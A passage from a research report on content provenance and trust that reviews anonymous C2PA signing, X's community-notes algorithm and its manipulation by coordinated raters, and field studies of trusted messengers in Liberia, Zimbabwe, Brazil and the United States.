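Pseudonymous keys go further. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores options from pseudonyms to full anonymity. Paquin, who also co-wrote the Microsoft report, considers a photographer who documents abuses by a hostile government. She wants to show that she works for an agency such as AFP or Reuters, but the agency doesn't want to be able to identify her, in case a court or the police demand her name.

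In a technique called a blind signature, the photographer creates a new key and disguises it mathematically. The agency confirms that she is on its staff and signs the disguised key. She then removes the disguise, and the agency's signature remains valid on a key it has never seen. Her pictures now carry proof that they came from someone the agency approved, but the agency can't tell which of its photographers took them.

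Anonymous signing hides a photographer's identity only if enough other people could have signed the picture. If the agency has two photographers in the country and one is on holiday, readers can work out that the other one signed. Reusing a key lets readers see that the same person took last month's reliable pictures, but it also links those pictures into the kind of profile that WITNESS fears. Using a new key for every picture prevents this, but then the photographer can't build a reputation. And if a member of staff signs a fake, the agency can't find out who did it. In every version the reader still has to trust the agency, so anonymous signing protects the signer but does little to persuade an audience that thinks AFP is lying.

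### Checkable by experts, believed by the public

Checks that are open to anyone can usually be done only by people with the skill, the time and the right software. Bluesky's technical rules call it "crucial" to confirm that an account's name and its underlying identifier point to each other. Syverson and Gerakines found no easy tool for this, which left 45 million users to check by hand. They believe their own tool is the first to automate the check, though only for some accounts.

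People who can't do the checking themselves have to decide whether to trust those who do, which raises the same suspicions again. Golaszewski's study has eleven authors, one of whom works for the US National Security Agency, and Syverson works for the US Naval Research Laboratory. Their arguments are public, and their employers have no bearing on whether a proof is correct, but a reader in Nairobi or Caracas who can't follow the proof has little else to judge it by.

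Open checking can still help a viewer who distrusts the certifier, if the certifier's opponents are free to do it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an official tool misreports a ministry's videos. If it did, she sees a 90 per cent chance that the ministry's critics would discover this within a year and that she would hear about it. After a year without complaints, her suspicion should fall from 50 to 9 per cent. She can reason this way without the arithmetic, but she needs critics who are competent, hostile and able to reach her. If censorship cuts the chance of hearing from them to 10 per cent, the same quiet year should lower her suspicion only to 47 per cent, even if the code is just as open.

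## Who can vouch when official institutions are not believed?

Most viewers won't inspect a public log, but they may believe someone who has, and that person need not work for an institution. Researchers have tested whether people believe other users, politicians from their own side, neighbours, friends and a civil society group. Nearly all of this work concerns whether a claim is true, so it is only indirect evidence that the same people could vouch for where a picture came from.

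### Notes written by other users

On X, users write community notes, short explanations that appear under a misleading post if enough raters find them helpful. *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis by the think tank ISD, reports that Meta launched its own version in April 2025 and that TikTok has added one alongside its existing fact-checking.

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* tests whether people trust a crowd more than experts. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. A control group saw only the posts, while the other groups also saw one of three kinds of fact-check on every misleading post.

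| Fact-check | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Bare flag credited to expert fact-checkers | 0.59 |
| Bare flag credited to community fact-checkers | 0.57 |
| Real community note from X, explaining the error | 0.63 |

The community flag did slightly worse than the expert flag, so participants did not trust the crowd more for being people like themselves. The notes apparently did better because they explained the error. But no group saw an explanation attributed to experts, which might have worked just as well.

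Among Trump supporters, replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 4.2 points out of 100 on politically neutral posts, but by only 2.3 points on misleading posts that suited their politics, where notes were most needed. Participants saw only notes that raters with differing views had already approved, so the experiment tested notes at their best.

Crowd fact-checking does not replace outside sources either. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed notes and ratings from X and found that raters considered a note more helpful if it linked to an unbiased source. Notes are much less useful to a reader who distrusts every source they could link to.

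### How opposed raters reach agreement

X doesn't publish a note just because most raters like it. Its system estimates a leaning for every rater and every note from the pattern of ratings, then predicts each rating as

predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + *r* × *n*.

Here *m* is the average rating, *g* is how generous the rater is, *r* is the rater's leaning and *n* is the note's leaning. The remaining term, *h*, is the approval that shared leanings can't explain. X publishes a note if *h* is high enough. Suppose that *m* is 0.2, *g* is zero, right-wing raters have a leaning of +1 and left-wing raters −1, and the threshold for *h* is 0.4.

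| | Partisan note | Broadly accepted note |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *n* | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Predicted rating from the right | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Predicted rating from the left | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average if nine in ten raters are right-wing | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Published | No | Yes |

A simple vote would favour the partisan note here because the right has more raters. The rule favours the note that both sides accept.

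For a distrusting reader, most of a note's value comes from raters on her own side. Suppose a Republican reads a note criticising a Republican politician. She thinks Democratic raters would approve 80 per cent of such notes, right or wrong, while Republican raters would approve 80 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the mistaken ones. Democratic approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives her no evidence, while Republican approval has a ratio of 8 and would raise her confidence in the note from 50 to 89 per cent. Republican approval resembles a statement against interest, except that she has to trust X's estimate of which side the raters are on.

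### Too few raters, and raters who cooperate

The need for agreement also delays notes, and many never appear. ISD studied more than a year of X's data and found that the features that make the system credible also limit its usefulness on polarising topics, where false claims can spread faster than raters with opposing views can agree.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X has tightened its rating thresholds for notes, but since late 2025 it has also used a second model, run after the main system, to publish notes with fewer ratings. *Needs More Ratings* proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it matches what the main system has accepted in earlier cases. This would help where raters are scarce, although any manipulation of the earlier decisions could carry over into later ones.

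Coordinated raters are a more serious threat. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which bad raters making up 5 to 20 per cent of raters could completely degrade the system, depending on how polarised the others were. At worst, they suppressed nearly all the helpful notes. In a country with 1,000 regular raters, that is 50 to 200 accounts, which a ministry or a large party could easily run.

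Manipulators could also pretend to belong to the other side. *Needs More Ratings* cites research in which strategically placed accounts faked agreement across party lines. If the Republican reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the "Republican" raters are impostors who approve 80 per cent of notes regardless of accuracy, she should expect them to approve 24 per cent of mistaken notes instead of 10. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 3.3, and her confidence in an approved note should reach only 77 per cent.

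### Community notes outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is thinner and mostly discouraging. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites the British think tank Demos, which found that notes were largely invisible to users during the UK riots of July and August 2024. The notes couldn't correct rumours that people had already acted on. In the Dutch experiment by Weikmann and colleagues, participants did see the note, and it worked best on people with little trust in fact-checkers. These results suggest that the wording of notes may transfer better to other countries than the system that selects them.

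In November 2025 Meta asked its Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, which countries it should leave out if it expanded community notes beyond the United States. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns of significant human rights risks in repressive states, in some elections, and during crises and conflicts. The Board's *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* adds that coordinated disinformation networks could abuse the notes. Meta replies in its *Community Notes PAO* that it already tracks many of the factors the Board recommended.

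The Board's advice leaves out many of the places where people most distrust official certifiers. That is reasonable because the agreement rule depends on people in opposing camps rating honestly and without fear. Opponents of a repressive government may not dare to rate, and the system would then measure agreement among the government's supporters. The single number for leaning also poorly fits countries divided by language, religion and region as well as party. The simulations were built on X's assumption that one number is enough, so they don't show how well the system would work in such places.

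### Speakers from the audience's own side

Berinsky's experiment on health reform suggested that a politician who speaks against his party's interest can persuade its supporters. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared such speakers with factual information from a state agency in two countries where a defeated president had alleged fraud.

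The American experiment involved 3,772 people and ran shortly before the 2022 midterm elections. One group read articles about Republican judges, governors and other leaders who accepted Joe Biden's victory in 2020. Another read information credited to the Department of Homeland Security about how officials protect ballots and voting machines. A third group read about subjects such as sauces and hiking. The Brazilian experiment involved 2,949 people in February 2023, weeks after supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress. The articles there quoted Bolsonaro's son Flávio and other allies, although one of the four main articles quoted neutral observers. The official information came from the country's election authority.

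| Percentage who accepted the result or were confident in it | Unrelated articles | Speakers against interest | Official information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans: Biden was the rightful winner | 71.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| Republicans: Biden was the rightful winner | 32.5 | 43.8 | 38.5 |
| All Brazilians: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| Brazilians warmest towards Bolsonaro: confident in the 2022 election | 20.0 | 28.5 | 28.2 |

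The speakers did better than the agency among Republicans. But official information also changed minds, including those of people who had reason to suspect its source, and in Brazil it reduced belief in fraud more than Bolsonaro's allies did. This suggests that a distrusted certifier does not always need a substitute. If an agency explains how it tests a voting machine, people can judge the process for themselves, which they cannot do from a seal marked "verified".

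The experiment can't isolate the speaker's effect because the articles also differed in content. Carey and colleagues divided participants by party and by feelings towards Trump or Bolsonaro, which only roughly indicate distrust of an agency. Participants also had to spend at least ten seconds on each article and reread it if they failed a question about it, which no platform could demand of its users.

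In the United States, the effects of the speakers' statements were mostly undetectable one to three months later, but the later surveys were smaller and their estimates did not differ clearly from the original ones. The effects of official information lasted somewhat better. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) also reports lasting gains from information.

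A follow-up American experiment placed a warning above the official information, saying that politically motivated groups were using misleading tactics to confuse voters. Belief in false claims among Republicans fell from 41.3 to 24.4 per cent with the warning and to 19.7 per cent without it. Carey and colleagues suspect that the warning reminded Republicans of fact-checkers, whom most of them consider unfair. A certifier may therefore do better to explain its procedure without mentioning people who spread lies.

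Such speakers are also hard to find, and Carey and colleagues point out that a politician who contradicts his own side can lose the standing that made the contradiction persuasive. If a Republican vouches for one video that is awkward for his party, his voters may see him as a traitor by the time the next one appears.

### Neighbours who can be held to account

In 2014 Liberia's government had to warn people about Ebola when many of them thought the government capable of killing for money. In a later survey in Monrovia, the capital, 38 per cent said they had believed at the start of the epidemic that the disease was a lie to attract foreign donations. The Ministry of Health sent its own staff door to door, and residents met them with disbelief and violence. It then recruited volunteers to visit homes in their own communities.

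*Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (Tsai, Morse and Blair, 2020) reports a survey of nearly 1,200 people in Monrovia in December 2014. It compares residents who remembered a visit with others from the same community who didn't.

| Outcome | Whole sample | Difference among people who reported a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the Ministry of Health | 27% | +9 points |
| Thought the ministry corrupt | 68% | −8 points |
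| Attended a banned gathering in the past two weeks | 23% | −10 points |
| Support for disputed rules such as the curfew (0 to 1) | 0.56 | +0.15 |

The visits were not randomized. Volunteers tried to reach every home but missed some, and Tsai and colleagues treat which homes were missed as close to chance. As evidence, they show that visited and unvisited people had similar incomes, education and past votes, and that people who trusted the government more in December were no more likely to receive a visit over the next three months. The comparison with the ministry's own staff is weaker because the staff went first, when fewer people believed in the disease. Part of the volunteers' success may therefore have come from the worsening epidemic.

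In about 80 interviews, Tsai and colleagues heard that the volunteers succeeded because residents could see whether a volunteer was getting richer and could find him if he had lied. Volunteers therefore gave out their phone numbers and showed people where they lived. One wrote his number on walls all over the community. But most of those interviewed had worked on the campaign, so this is largely the messengers' own account of why people listened to them. Familiarity was not the main reason for their success. Only 30 per cent of people who reported a visit had known the visitor beforehand, and some volunteers faced insults and stones at first.

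The idea can be put as a simple condition. A messenger has reason to be honest if

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that listeners discover a lie, *L* is what they can then make him lose and *G* is what he gains by lying. An official who lives across the city loses little in their neighbourhood, so *L* is small. A volunteer who has shown people his front door has made *L* large on purpose. In MIT's *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic*, Tsai compares the volunteers to guarantors who co-sign a loan for the government.

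The volunteers still needed the ministry's T-shirts and identity cards. Two-thirds of residents thought the ministry corrupt, but they were so wary of strangers that official identification was essential for a first hearing. The distrusted government's mark was useful as evidence of who had sent the visitor, but residents had reason to believe what he said because he was exposed to their anger.

Tsai and colleagues expect this method to matter most where people think the government is malevolent, as in Guinea or Mali at the time. Where people think it only lacks resources, as in Malawi or Zambia, officials might persuade them directly. This is the difference between distrust and low trust. Their survey covered one city, so it can't test this prediction. The researchers also acknowledge that it isn't always good for such governments to become persuasive.

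### A trusted group on WhatsApp

In Zimbabwe, a civil society organisation reached people without any government involvement. Kubatana, founded in 2001, sends news about civil and human rights to more than 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. For *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) worked with Kubatana on two weekly messages early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one about social distancing and the other debunking a fake cure. Each message went to a random half of the mailing lists on Monday and to the rest on Saturday, with a survey on the Thursday in between.

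People who already had the message scored about seven percentage points higher on the factual questions. In a list experiment in the same survey, which hid each person's answer, an estimated 37 per cent of those still waiting for the message had broken the lockdown to visit friends or relatives, compared with 7 per cent of those who had received it.

Such a large change in behaviour after one message is reason for caution. Only 2 per cent of subscribers answered the first survey and 1 per cent the second, fewer than 900 responses in all, and list experiments are imprecise with so few responses. Everyone had chosen to subscribe to a human rights group, so the experiment shows what a trusted source can do for its own audience. It doesn't show that Kubatana could persuade Zimbabweans who see it as an opposition mouthpiece, or that the same text from the health ministry would have failed.

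Kubatana tripled its weekly messages for the experiment, and four people unsubscribed in two weeks, which was highly unusual for the group. A group that adds a verdict to every suspicious video might also tire the readers who trust it.

### Corrections from friends and strangers

Experiments give friends only a small advantage over strangers as replacements for distrusted institutions. In *No “Me” in Misinformation*, Tandoc, Lee and colleagues (2023) sent WhatsApp corrections to 114 students in Singapore over five days. Overall, the students rated corrections from people they knew as no more credible than those from strangers. Knowing the sender made a correction more credible only in group chats. Only a small group of students received each combination of sender and chat type, and students in Singapore are not typical of people who distrust institutions.

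An experiment in India with about 5,100 people suggests that who sends a correction may matter little. BOOM's *How to be a fact checking warrior on WhatsApp* quotes Sumitra Badrinathan, one of the researchers, as saying that an unsourced correction from "a random guy" worked about as well as fact-checks from credible sources. If so, a little public disagreement in a chat may be enough to make people reconsider. That would also help anyone trying to cast doubt on a true report, as Russia's pseudo fact-checks do.

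Trusting the source of a correction may leave people more likely to believe misinformation later. *The Elephant in the Room* (Wang and Yu, 2024) found that, among 1,645 people, those who trusted the sources of corrections more also believed more of the misinformation they had seen before. Wang and Yu suggest that people who trust a corrector accept the verdict without much thought, then forget the verdict while the claim still feels familiar. This is a correlation, and people who trust correctors may just be more inclined to believe things in general. It is still a reason for a trusted voucher to explain its verdicts.

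### Whom people say they would choose

Many people still choose the government when asked directly. For *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people, mostly from the United States and Europe, about digital proof that an account belongs to a real and unique person without revealing who that person is. Most trusted government above other issuers in all six situations discussed, from banking to social media, and non-profit organisations came next. Some accepted private companies for social media and chatbots.

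One participant rejected government credentials for social media, saying that she was "not fool to allow govt to another layer of surveillance". She objected to being watched and might still have accepted a government credential at a bank. The participants were well educated, and about two-thirds had a background in technology, so their answers can't show how common either view is.

People can distrust what a government says and still prefer it as an issuer of identity, because it already holds birth records and passports and so is well placed to know who is real. For checking footage, the BBC's interviewees wanted an independent body. In Zimbabwe, Bowles and colleagues asked people which sources they trusted most for information about COVID-19 on WhatsApp. International organisations came first, followed by local civil society groups and then messages that mentioned a news source.

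### Origin, truth and capture

A provenance signal needs somebody who knows where an item came from, and many of the people an audience trusts don't know that. The table is inferred from the cases above, because these vouchers have not been asked to authenticate a picture in any experiment.

| Voucher | Could they vouch for a picture's origin? | Could they vouch for a claim's truth? | How someone might capture them |
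|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | Yes for recycled footage, by linking to the earlier version, but rarely for new footage | Yes, where public evidence exists | Coordinate raters, or have the platform change the rules |
| Speaker from the audience's own side | Only if they made or handled the file | Yes, if the audience agrees on where their interest lies | Bribe or threaten them, or pass off a loyalist as an opponent |
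| Neighbour | Yes for local events, by saying who filmed and from where | Yes, on local matters | Pay or threaten them |
| Civil society group | Yes, by signing its own material and checking other people's | Yes, within its expertise | Control its registration or funding, or label it a foreign agent |
| Friend | Only for what she recorded, since she mostly forwards other people's files | Only for what she witnessed | Deceive her first, take over her account or imitate her voice |
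| Issuer of personhood credentials | No, because a real person can post a fake | No | Issue credentials to fake people |

With C2PA's identity extension, an opposition politician could easily countersign a government's video of a ballot count. The signature would show that he endorsed the video, but viewers would find it persuasive because of his politics. If he had only watched the video afterwards, his endorsement would be no evidence of how officials made it.

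A neighbour's accountability is harder to attach to a signature, because it depends on people being able to find him, and someone who sees the signature 500 kilometres away can't confront him. Publishing his address would restore some accountability but also expose him to the police. Several local people could vouch for a witness's signing key without naming her publicly, but readers elsewhere would have to decide whether to trust those people.

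Personhood credentials could protect community notes without certifying any content. If each person could hold only one rating account, a manipulator who wanted hundreds of accounts would need hundreds of real people. But a government that issued the credentials could give its own agents as many as it liked. Governments, the issuers most participants preferred, are therefore a poor choice in countries where officials are the most likely manipulators.

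Impostors may not need to capture a trusted voucher, because they can use its name. *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) notes that disinformation often cites reputable sources to appear more credible. A forged Kubatana message would probably fool more of its subscribers than a forged ministry message would, since they believe Kubatana. A signature would help them tell the group's own messages from imitations, but a small rights group in Harare, like an outlet in exile, might struggle to get onto IPTC's list.
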